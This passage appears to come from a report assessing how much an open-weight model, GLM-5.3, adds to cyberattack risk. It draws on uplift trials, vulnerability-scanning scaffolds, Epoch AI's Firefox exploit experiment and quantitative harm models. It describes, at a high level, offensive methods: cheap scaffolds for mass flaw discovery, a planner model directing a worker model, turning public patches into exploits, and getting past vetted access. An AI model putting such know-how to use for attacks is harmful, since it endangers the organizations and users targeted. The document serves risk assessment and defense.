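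Detecting a small effect takes a very large study. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. If 5% of people succeed without the model, a study needs about 76 people in each group to detect a rise to 25%, and about 715 to detect a rise to 10%. The larger study would need about 1,430 penetration testers in total, more than most organizations could recruit.

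Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed existing studies, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found few adequate ones. The usual problems were too few participants, missing comparison groups and methods too different to allow comparison of results. Hong and colleagues used better methods in their laboratory trial of novices. They registered their plan in advance and kept the investigators from knowing which participants could use language models, but their trial was also too small.

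### A randomized trial of cyberattacks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized cyber trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Participants attempted three complete attack chains, with challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

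Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so completion rates there could hardly show any benefit. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. The novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills, the motivation to keep going, or both.

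Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences are also not statistically significant. Because they cover only people who finished, and those who finished with AI may have differed from those who finished without it, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

The trial probably understates what a similar person could do with GLM-5.3. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. GLM-5.3, by contrast, refused none of Irregular's tasks. The participants also used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out every step themselves.

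RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The agent's operator used simple prompts that required no real security knowledge, and stepped in only occasionally, when a process hung. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 in CAISI's comparison of cyber ability, so someone who can install a similar agent could probably get similar results with GLM-5.2.

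RAND published the follow-up only four weeks after the trial. Human studies take so long that a newer model can make the results out of date before they are published. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores and using human trials mainly for spot checks. These predictions could be badly wrong for a model that matches the frontier in one dangerous skill but lags in autonomy, if they are based on data from models whose skills improved together.

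Skilled people may benefit more from agents than novices do. Hack The Box, a company that runs security competitions, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 capture-the-flag tasks. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), agents made experienced teams considerably more productive, but less-skilled teams did worse with them. The comparison was not randomized, so the teams with agents may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, the result points in the opposite direction from RAND's trial. Neither study shows how much GLM-5.3 would help an experienced intruder who lacks zero-days.

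### A cheap scaffold for finding flaws

A scaffold can make up for a model's lack of persistence, because an ordinary program can keep the list of tasks, start each one and store the results. AISLE tested how simple such a program could be. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes nano-analyzer, a single file of about 1,700 lines that AISLE has made public. It puts every file of the target software through three steps:

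1. A model writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside input enters.
2. A new request, which includes the briefing, asks the model for possible flaws.
3. Further requests challenge each suspected flaw, with searches of the rest of the code, and a last one decides whether to keep it.

The model never runs code, plans or chooses where to look next. AISLE's earlier test gave small models a single function that contained a known flaw. This time the program used gpt-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, to go through the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines.

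The scan took ten hours and turned up hundreds of suspected flaws. AISLE ranked them by confidence and used coding assistants to examine the top 30 to 40. A number of these were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them. One was a memory error about 26 years old, though it was still unclear whether an attacker could exploit it.

Scanning the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels and running all the comparison tests cost less than $100 in total. That figure covers only the charges for using the models, not the working time of AISLE's experts. Fort doesn't say how many of the hundreds of suspected flaws were real, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

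The additional steps seem to have reduced false alarms on fixed code. AISLE ran six models three times each on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found. The models detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the fixed version, they raised a false alarm in 1 of 18 runs, compared with 12 of 18 when AISLE had shown models only the function. The two tests may not have used the same models.

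nano-analyzer has clear limits. AISLE wrote its prompts for memory errors in two programming languages, and Fort expects it to miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It also stops at a suspected flaw. Someone still has to show that the flaw is real and, for an attack, build the exploit.

### OpenAI's Linux pipeline

OpenAI built a much larger system, described in *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 4, 2026), in which "scout" and "analyst" agents search the Linux kernel for flaws. Later stages validate each flaw, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch. In one run, the system validated 948 vulnerabilities for $1.2 million in API fees. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,280 per vulnerability.

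All 948 were local privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it. An intruder would still need another way to get that initial access. The price also leaves out the work of the engineers who designed the pipeline.

The model in that run was GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced the next day in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as a model for finding and validating exploitable flaws. OpenAI restricts it to approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) relays a comparison with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same scaffold. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948, while GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits for 166.

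GPT-5.6 Sol is better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits, so GLM-5.3 would probably do no better than Sol in OpenAI's pipeline and fall far short of GPT-6 Cyber. This is limited reassurance, because an attacker may need only one working exploit.

### Whether the system or the model matters more

AISLE argues that a good system with a cheap model can substitute for an expensive model, while OpenAI says in its post that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. These conclusions are compatible, though each suits the company's business, since AISLE sells a system and OpenAI sells models.

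AISLE's own results show that the choice of model matters. With the same scaffold on three test flaws, gpt-5.4 succeeded in all nine runs and gpt-5.4-nano in five of nine. But price was a poor guide to ability. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in nine of ten runs, although gpt-5.4 costs about 60 times as much per input token.

OpenAI's comparison shows that a stronger model built more exploits with the same scaffold, but not that each exploit cost less. OpenAI reports 166 exploits for GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't give the cost of that run. At GPT-6 Cyber's price of about $1,280 per exploit, 166 would cost roughly $210,000. If GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost less than that, it was cheaper per exploit.

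The stage of the attack probably explains most of the disagreement. Searching for relatively simple memory errors takes thousands of separate attempts, so a program that covers every file can compensate for a mediocre model. Building an exploit takes a long chain of reasoning about one flaw, and a simple scaffold helps less with this. In an Anthropic experiment on building exploits for a set of Firefox flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, a newer model, produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment on the same flaws.

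Scaffolds can still narrow the gap between models considerably. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* (May 2026), Iozzo found that open-weight models other than GLM-5.1 trailed Claude Opus on harder targets, but that a good scaffold closed most of the difference. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. NSFOCUS's system similarly narrowed the gap between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, though partly because GLM-5.3 had less room to improve.

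GLM-5.3 is weakest after the exploit, so the most important thing to test is whether a scaffold can help it at that stage. Anthropic's experiment with the Incalmo toolkit suggests that a scaffold can, but nobody has published a version of that experiment with GLM-5.3.

Scaffolds are also becoming faster to build. OpenAI's *Patch the planet* reports that engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build an automated testing lab in less than a day, work they estimate would ordinarily take at least several weeks. They were experts using a restricted model, so a novice couldn't expect to save as much time, but a competent criminal group might save some.

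To separate the two effects, evaluators should run several models with several scaffolds on the same tasks. A good minimum is GLM-5.3, its predecessor and a frontier model, each with a plain scaffold and with the best public one. The better scaffold is a general aid if it raises all three models' scores equally, but if it raises GLM-5.3's scores most, it supplies something that GLM-5.3 in particular lacks.

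### A second model that plans

An attacker could also have another model plan the attack and pass the security work to GLM-5.3. The planner would decide the order of the steps, keep track of what GLM-5.3 had found and abandon approaches that weren't working, so it wouldn't need to be good at finding flaws itself.

The planner could be a closed frontier model, but its developer might refuse the requests or ban the account. An open-weight planner avoids both risks, but it may be about as weak at long tasks as GLM-5.3. Running a planner probably adds little to the cost of computing, because it can work from short summaries and leave the detailed work to the other model.

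There is little direct evidence on such pairs of models. RAND saw one model benefit from another's earlier progress on the same target, but this was not a planned division of labour. AISLE used coding assistants to check the findings of gpt-5.4-nano, which shows that a cheap model can do most of the work and leave the final judgement to a more capable system. Neither case involved one model directing another through a network.

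Evaluators can test a pair by adapting the synergy ratio, which Vaccaro and colleagues propose for people and AI. It divides the result of the combination by the result of the better member working alone. Suppose that GLM-5.3 completes 10% of runs on a range, the planner completes 30%, and the pair completes 54%. The ratio is 54/30 = 1.8, so the pair is well worth using. If the pair completed only 31%, GLM-5.3 would add little to what the planner achieves alone, and an attacker would have little reason to include it.

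Another useful test is to replace GLM-5.3 in the pair with a model that is worse at finding flaws. If the new pair does just as well, GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws isn't what makes the original pair dangerous on that range. Most ranges would probably give that result, because they rarely require finding a new vulnerability. A fair test of the pair needs a range where that is the only way in.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

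The most detailed public test of GLM-5.3 with human preparation comes from Epoch AI, which tested whether the model could, on its own, work out a flaw in Mozilla's Firefox browser from the fix and exploit it. When Mozilla fixes a flaw, the corrected code becomes public before the update reaches users, so an attacker can use the flaw against people who don't yet have the update.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. In each case, it built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. An attacker could have used the same method to steal saved passwords or the browser data that keeps people logged in.

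For each version of the browser, GLM-5.3 received a copy, a few simple tools and the information public on the release date, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the current release, then gave it no more help. It had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took about 12 hours.

| Work | Epoch AI's researchers | GLM-5.3 |
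|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and goal | Chose Firefox, the type of attack and what counted as success | |
| Preparing the test | Built an offline environment, supplied the tools and ran preliminary tests | |
| Finding the flaws | Suggested looking at recent fixes | Recognized which fixes concerned security, although Mozilla described them as ordinary improvements, and chose which to use |
| Building the attack | | Wrote the code, diagnosed crashes and dropped approaches that failed |
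| Getting past further protections | | For the most recent versions, found and used a second flaw that was not public |
| Using it against victims | Did not attempt this | |

KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 found the second flaw by itself in every attempt on those versions. The experiment also shows that the model can find a real zero-day when it needs one to finish a job. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27.

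A successful attack on one version of Firefox cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building the offline environment and preliminary testing. The six successful attacks account for about $6,000 of that, so roughly 94% or more went on preparation and testing. These figures don't include the researchers' time.

Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on Chrome without a comparable success. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that such attacks would fail with better prompts or another model. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model due out days later that might be stronger at this work. But the failure fits the Japanese institute's results, in which GLM-5.3 fully exploited some flaws in one component of Chrome without the browser's other defences in place.

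GLM-5.3 sustained its effort for 12 to 48 hours despite its weak autonomy, on a task that suited it. It could test each idea on its own copy of Firefox, and a failed attempt alerted nobody. An intruder in a company network has neither advantage.

The six-for-six result also doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox patches. Epoch AI let GLM-5.3 choose among the available fixes, and the model needed only one successful attack per version. If its chances with each patch were independent, a model that succeeds with 8 of 18 patches would succeed with at least one of five about 95% of the time.

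### The first attacker and later imitators

Ament and colleagues designed the test to simulate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. What GLM-5.3 received during each run fits that description, but the people who prepared the test do not. A novice could probably operate the finished set-up for $1,000, but producing it took researchers who knew what to try and had the resources for many failed attempts.

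A first attacker might spend less than Epoch AI did, because they wouldn't need the offline environment. Epoch AI used it to keep GLM-5.3 from reading information published after each version came out, and no such information exists yet for the current version. The cost for a first attacker could therefore be anywhere from $1,000 to more than $100,000, and the published figures don't allow a narrower estimate.

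The first attacker also risks choosing a target like Chrome. Suppose that an effort costing $100,000 succeeds against half of all targets. An attacker who keeps trying new targets would spend $200,000 on average to get its first success. An imitator who obtains the working set-up would spend about $1,000, or 200 times less.

Even imitators who lack the set-up benefit from knowing that the approach worked, which model was used and roughly how much it cost. That knowledge removes much of the financial risk. They would still have to solve the technical problems, which the fix in Firefox 159 has made harder. But much of the set-up would remain useful for later versions, whereas an exploit loses its value as users install the fix.

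Neither the first attacker nor the imitator would have a complete operation. Anthropic notes that a real campaign built on recently fixed flaws also requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. A criminal group that already has people for that work could get the exploit it lacks for $1,000.

### Choosing the assistance for a test

An assessor should test the model with the best assistance that the relevant actor could obtain. Testing GLM-5.3 alone would underestimate what a criminal group could do with it, while testing it with the help of a state's specialists would overestimate what a novice could do. The table lists suggested assistance for each actor, with budgets that are rough judgements.

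| Actor | Operator | Scaffold | Second model | Budget for preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | A person with no security background | Public software, used as supplied | Any model available to the public | Hundreds of dollars |
| Criminal group | An experienced intruder | Public software, adapted over several weeks | The best open-weight model | About $100,000, as in Epoch AI's experiment |
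| State team | Specialists for every stage | A custom system, with further training of the model | Any open-weight model and possibly private ones | Millions of dollars |

The team that prepares the assistance should work on practice targets and stop making changes before the real test. Otherwise it may build the solution into the tools, as may partly have happened with Incalmo. The test should use targets that the team has never seen and cover the whole attack, including initial entry that requires a new vulnerability.

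Assessors should repeat the test with the same people and software, but replace GLM-5.3 with an older model such as GLM-5.2. If the group succeeds just as often, it has gained little from the newer model. Assessors should also report the cost of preparation separately from the cost of each later attack, because averaging them would understate the cost of the first attack and overstate the cost of repeating it.

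A failed attempt means little unless the reader knows its budget. "Epoch AI did not compromise Chrome with GLM-5.3 after spending about $100,000" is accurate and gives a reader some idea of which attackers might still succeed. The evidence does not support the much stronger statement that "GLM-5.3 could not compromise Chrome". The statement should also include the date, because a better public scaffold can make the same downloaded model more capable.

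## Estimating how much harm the skill adds

A test with realistic assistance shows how often a given attacker would succeed with GLM-5.3. The harm that follows also depends on how many attacks people attempt and how much damage each success does. Risk analysts multiply the three:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The model's contribution is the difference between this figure with the model and without it. For one kind of attack,

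added harm = (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *H*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *H*₀)

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance of success and *H* the harm per success. The subscript 1 stands for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it. Adding up the results for every kind of attack gives the total.

The harm a model adds can be measured against a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI, or against one that already has other models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use the first baseline, as do Anterola and colleagues. The second is more relevant to a decision about GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.2 and several closed models already exist. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, warn that comparing each new model only with existing ones can gradually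 make intolerable risks seem normal. If five successive models each add 20% to the harm, none looks alarming compared with its predecessor, yet the total grows about 2.5-fold. An assessor should therefore report the added harm against both baselines.

### Four stages and three kinds of attacker

The chance of success in this equation is again the product of the stage probabilities. The numbers in this example are illustrative. An attack consists of discovery and three later stages. A model with narrow parity raises the chance of success at discovery to 0.5. The model doesn't help people with the later stages, but it can attempt them itself when it works alone.

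| Attacker | Discovery, without and with the model | Each of the three later stages | Success without the model | Success with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled group | 0.1, then 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.4% | 17.2% |
| Novice | 0.01, then 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| Model alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | | 1.35% |

With the model, the skilled group's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.7³ = 17.2%. The model raises the novice's chance 50-fold and the skilled group's only five-fold, but the novice still almost always fails. Ranking the attackers by how many times their chances grew would therefore put the wrong one first.

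The harm the model adds also depends on the number of attempts. If skilled groups make 1,000 attempts a year, the model gives them about 137 additional successes. Novices making 100,000 attempts gain about 49. If people start 100,000 unaided runs of the model, 1,350 succeed, about ten times the skilled groups' gain.

Even a success rate of 1.35% could be profitable. At AISI's estimate of $46 for a full run with GLM-5.2, 100,000 runs would cost $4.6 million, or about $3,400 per success.

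Two corrections reduce the unaided runs' lead over the skilled group. If attackers could already run an older model that succeeds 0.5% of the time, only about 850 of the 1,350 unaided successes are new. A skilled group can also do more harm per success, because it can pick a company that will pay a large ransom, while an unaided model succeeds mostly where defences are poor. If the group does more than about ten times as much harm per success, its 137 additional successes do more harm than all 1,350 unaided ones.

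In the example, the number of unaided successes also depends heavily on the model's weaker skills. Perfect discovery would only double it, to 2,700. Raising the success rate at each later stage from 0.3 to 0.5 instead would increase it to 6,250. The same improvement might add nothing for the skilled group, which does those stages itself.

Multiplying the stages assumes that there is only one way in. New vulnerabilities add less the more ways in an attacker already has. Murray and colleagues distinguish attackers who can try several routes from those who have to choose one. Suppose the skilled group also has stolen passwords that get it in 30% of the time. If it can try both routes, 1,000 attempts with the model yield 96 additional successes instead of 137. If it can try only one, it switches from the passwords to the new vulnerabilities, and the gain is 69.

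### Detection, shared failures and reused exploits

The stage probabilities in the example, like results from most cyber ranges, don't account for defenders noticing an intruder. Suppose that at each later stage defenders catch 10% of the skilled intruders who would otherwise have got through, and 60% of the novices and unaided runs, which make more noise. The skilled groups' gain then falls from 137 to 100, while the unaided successes fall from 1,350 to 86. The skilled groups' gain becomes the larger of the two once defenders catch more than about 58% of unaided runs at each later stage.

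Multiplying the average success rates of each stage can be misleading when the stages share causes of failure. Suppose the model gets through each later stage 55% of the time against half of all victims, and 5% of the time against the other half. The average at each stage is still 30%. But the chance of completing the attack is 0.5 × (0.55³ + 0.05³)/2 = 4.2%, three times the original figure, because a victim with one weak defence tends to have others. An evaluator who measures each stage on a fresh set of victims and multiplies the averages would get the lower figure.

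Many attacks can also fail together, since 100,000 runs of one model share the same tendencies. If a defensive update stops every run in nine years out of ten, and 13,500 runs succeed in the tenth, the average is still 1,350 a year. Expected harm doesn't change, but a government or an insurer would have to prepare for a very different problem. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

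The example also has each attacker repeat discovery for each victim, but a single exploit can work against thousands of organizations. If someone used the model to build such an exploit and shared it with everybody, discovery would be certain for all three kinds of attacker, which would roughly double their gains and leave their order unchanged. But if the skilled groups had been spending most of their time searching for flaws, a ready-made exploit might let them make ten times as many attempts, and they would then overtake the unaided runs.

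| Assumption | Added successes, skilled groups | Added successes, novices | Successes, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 137 | 49 | 1,350 |
| Defenders catch 10% of skilled intruders and 60% of others at each later stage | 100 | 3 | 86 |
| Everyone has a working exploit | 309 | 99 | 2,700 |
| Everyone has one, and skilled groups make ten times as many attempts | 3,396 | 99 | 2,700 |

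Under these assumptions, the most harmful use of the model depends on detection and on how many attacks a skilled group can handle, so knowing that the model has weak autonomy isn't enough to identify that use. Tests of the model alone can't measure either factor.

### An estimate of $67.9 billion a year

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied the same equation to cybercrime worldwide, for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They start from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate that cybercrime without AI does $500 billion of harm a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten kinds of attack, then estimate how many more attacks AI would cause and how many of those would succeed.

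The estimate for ransomware against large companies assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of harm per success. It also assumes that AI adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these succeed, because Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs. The added harm is therefore 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year. For all ten kinds of attack, the total is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public API, a connection that lets outside software use a model running on the developer's computers.

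For other forms of release, Anterola and colleagues multiply this figure by an exposure multiplier, the ratio of harm under that form of release to harm under a public API.

| Form of release | Exposure multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.0 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1.0 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
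| Internal use only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Each multiplier combines the share of attackers who can get the model, how much of its ability they keep, how fast they can use it and how often they escape detection, plus an allowance for leaks. The ranges reflect differences between attackers. Vetting keeps out nearly all novices (a multiplier of 0.001) but fewer state teams (0.09), which can pose as legitimate customers. The multipliers for safety filters instead fall with skill, from 0.60 for the least skilled attackers to 0.45 for the most skilled, which seems odd because skilled attackers should find it easier to get round a filter.

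Anterola and colleagues then calculate how far a developer would have to cut exposure to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives about 1.5% of public access. The $1 billion threshold comes from SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, which applies it to damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with an annual total of harm mostly from small crimes, which they acknowledge is a different quantity. The 1.5% also depends on the $500 billion estimate, and would be 7.4% at the lower end of that estimate and 0.74% at the upper end.

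Most of the inputs are the authors' own priors, initial judgements that evidence should later replace. These include the exposure multipliers, the number of additional attacks and the division among ten kinds of attack, whose baseline figures were chosen to add up to $500 billion. The $500 billion and the range result come from outside sources. Anterola and colleagues warn against using any of the values for release decisions without independent validation, and make only one strong claim, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year.

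Even that conclusion doesn't apply to GLM-5.3. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and other high-volume crime. The estimate for a model that never completed The Last Ones would still be about $49.9 billion. These figures measure the difference from a world without AI, but criminals already have other models that can write phishing emails. Compared with what criminals can already do with those models, a model whose strength is finding flaws probably adds little to this kind of crime.

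The attacks where GLM-5.3's skill should matter most contribute almost nothing to the total. For attacks that use zero-days against well-defended organizations, the calculation starts from 2,500 attempts a year without AI, a 20% success rate and $50 million in harm per success. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds 5% more attempts, mostly by less skilled newcomers, and that 1% of these succeed, which adds $0.06 billion in harm a year. They leave out any improvement by existing attackers. If a better supply of flaws raised those attackers' success rate from 20% to 21%, the added harm would be $1.25 billion a year, about 20 times as much.

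The central calculation counts only additional attempts, so the same omission affects all ten kinds of attack. In the four-stage example, the skilled groups' entire gain came from existing attempts succeeding more often. With 10% more attempts, the method of Anterola and colleagues would count 17 added successes there instead of 137. Their general equation does allow for a change in the success rate, so a later version could include it.

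Estimates of the success rate for attacks on large companies also conflict. Anterola and colleagues got 60% from the range, but multiplying stage probabilities borrowed from Murray and colleagues gives 8.4%. Anterola's team calls the discrepancy an open question. Using the lower figure would reduce the contribution of these attacks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

The estimate also leaves out any benefit to defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive AI prevented 75% of the added high-volume crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

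### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Murray and colleagues tried to replace such priors with a structured survey of experts, called expert elicitation. They built nine scenarios but surveyed human experts on only one, ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. They estimate that, without AI, ten criminal groups of about ten people would each make 200 attempts a year. An attempt has nine uncertain stages, whose success probabilities range from 50% to 90% and multiply to 6.4%. At about $0.8 million per successful attack, the expected harm is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

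These baseline figures suggest that better discovery would add little to this crime. Getting into the victim's network already succeeds 60% of the time, so even a model that made entry certain could raise the overall success rate only from 6.4% to 10.7%. The groups also have plenty of potential victims, because so many companies leave known flaws unfixed. They are limited more by staff time. Murray and colleagues assume that half of all attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten, and conclude that a group could realistically manage about 150 attempts a year. A model would relieve that limit if it took over the later stages of an attack, but not if it only found new flaws. GLM-5.3's discovery skill should matter more to groups that want to attack better-defended companies.

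Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine took part. For each number in the scenario, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They did this for five levels of AI ability, making 50 sets of estimates in all, then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. This procedure, known as IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), is meant to reduce overconfidence.

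The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some sensibly gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's, but others showed almost no such pattern. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the harm per success were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of about 37. In some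 cases, the human experts expected an increase in total risk more than ten times larger than the simulated experts did.

The simulated experts put the harm from the ransomware scenario, if attackers had the best AI of October 2025, at between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year. In two other scenarios, the calculated harm fell when attackers gained access to AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who expected the tools to create friction and gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline.

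Narrow parity poses a further problem for this method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, has experts infer AI's effect from the hardest benchmark task that a model solves more than 90% of the time. They assume that it can also solve the easier tasks, and judge what broader abilities this implies. Solving a hard discovery task would suggest that GLM-5.3 is more capable inside a network than it is. Murray and colleagues link each stage to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench, and admit that neither is ideal for assessing movement through a network. Cybench has also become too easy for the leading models.

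A better survey for GLM-5.3 would give the experts a separate result for each group of stages, such as its discovery score and its record on Irregular's attack scenarios. It would also need to be repeated often. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study in which seven experts gave full answers, used a baseline chance of 25% that a criminal group would successfully develop and deploy malware. It concluded that the models of the time might improve the likelihood of success by 5–10%, but that estimate is of little use for judging the models of late 2026.

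### Updating the estimate with a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to keep such estimates current. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which influence which. Each node has a probability for every state it can be in, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When there is new evidence about one node, a standard calculation revises the probabilities of the others.

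Suppose an assessor thinks GLM-5.3 is equally likely to have a 30% or a 2% success rate in attacks on company networks, which gives an expected success rate of 16%. The model then fails ten range runs in a row. This would happen 2.8% of the time if its true rate were 30%, and 82% of the time if it were 2%. The probability that the true rate is 30% drops from 50% to about 3%, and the expected success rate drops to 2.9%. Estimated harm from unaided runs falls by the same proportion, about four fifths.

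A network can also represent shared causes. In the earlier example of easy and hard victims, the strength of the victim's defences would become a node with an arrow to each later stage, and the network would then give the correct 4.2%. Assessors can vary one node at a time to see which affects harm most, or work backwards from a bad outcome to its most likely causes.

Murray and colleagues use expert elicitation to get the numbers and a Bayesian network to combine them. Each stage in their fairly simple network either succeeds or fails, and they note that the network can't be used to work out how success at one stage changes the chances of success at another. An assessor would need a more detailed network to enter a range result such as "reached step 11 and stalled".

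Jackson and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks cope better with scarce data than Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random values to show the spread of possible results and typically needs historical data. The two methods differ less than this suggests, since Murray and colleagues run Monte Carlo simulations on their experts' estimated ranges within a Bayesian network. Both methods need numerical inputs. Jackson and colleagues concede that data on AI-enabled attacks is often unavailable, that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that a network becomes obsolete unless someone maintains both its numbers and its structure. They illustrate the approach with phishing, breaking the threat into variables and listing the evidence that could inform each. This is a plan for a network, and the network's usefulness will depend on whether it can predict incidents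 its builders haven't seen.

### False precision or exposed assumptions

One objection is that these calculations turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. People may repeat "$67.9 billion" or "1.5% of public access" without the warnings attached, and a developer could adjust a few priors until it got the answer it wanted. Jackson and colleagues reply that probability distributions prevent the false precision of single numbers, but they do so only partly. A distribution built from overconfident guesses will be too narrow, and the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the human experts.

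A better defence, from Murray and colleagues, is that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. If Anterola and colleagues had written only that "AI poses a serious cyber risk", for example, readers could not have seen their assumption that existing users of zero-days gain nothing, or the seven-fold conflict over success rates. Because they published every input, readers can change one and see how the result changes. A developer that manipulated its priors would also have to do so in public.

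The calculations are worth doing, but the totals are not yet reliable enough to use in deciding whether to release a model. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the top of the range is 200 times the bottom, which supports that advice. Comparisons are more reliable because an error common to both sides cancels out. For instance, the $500 billion baseline affects every form of release equally, so it doesn't change which form does more harm.

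Break-even points are more useful still, since they show evaluators what to measure. In the four-stage example, evaluators need to know only whether defenders catch more or less than about 58% of unaided runs at each later stage. Testing GLM-5.3 on a cyber range with active defenders could show which is true for that model. The number of attempts is harder to estimate because it depends on what criminals do. For the ransomware groups alone, Murray and colleagues give plausible ranges of 1 to 40 groups and 75 to 500 attempts each. No test of a model can narrow those ranges; that would take better records of real attacks, including the failed ones that victims seldom report.

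## Adjusting for release, safeguards and defenders' preparation time

The number of people who attempt an attack with a model depends partly on who can get it, which its developer decides at release. Two models with the same test scores can therefore pose different dangers. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by assuming that open weights do twice as much harm as a public API, but a single multiplier can't show that the form of release affects strong and weak skills differently.

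### The same skills under three forms of release

A developer that runs a model as a monitored service can screen requests, close suspicious accounts and tighten the safeguards later. Monitoring works better against some stages of an attack than others. A request to copy a named company's customer database is plainly suspicious, but a request to find flaws in an open-source program looks the same whether it comes from a maintainer or a criminal. Monitoring therefore protects least against the search for flaws, which is GLM-5.3's strongest skill. Weak autonomy helps the monitors a little, because someone who has to steer the model through an intrusion sends more requests that could reveal the attack.

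Vetted access suits vulnerability discovery better because many of the people with a good reason to search a program for flaws are easy to identify. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The main weakness is that an attacker could pose as a legitimate customer or take over a real customer's account.

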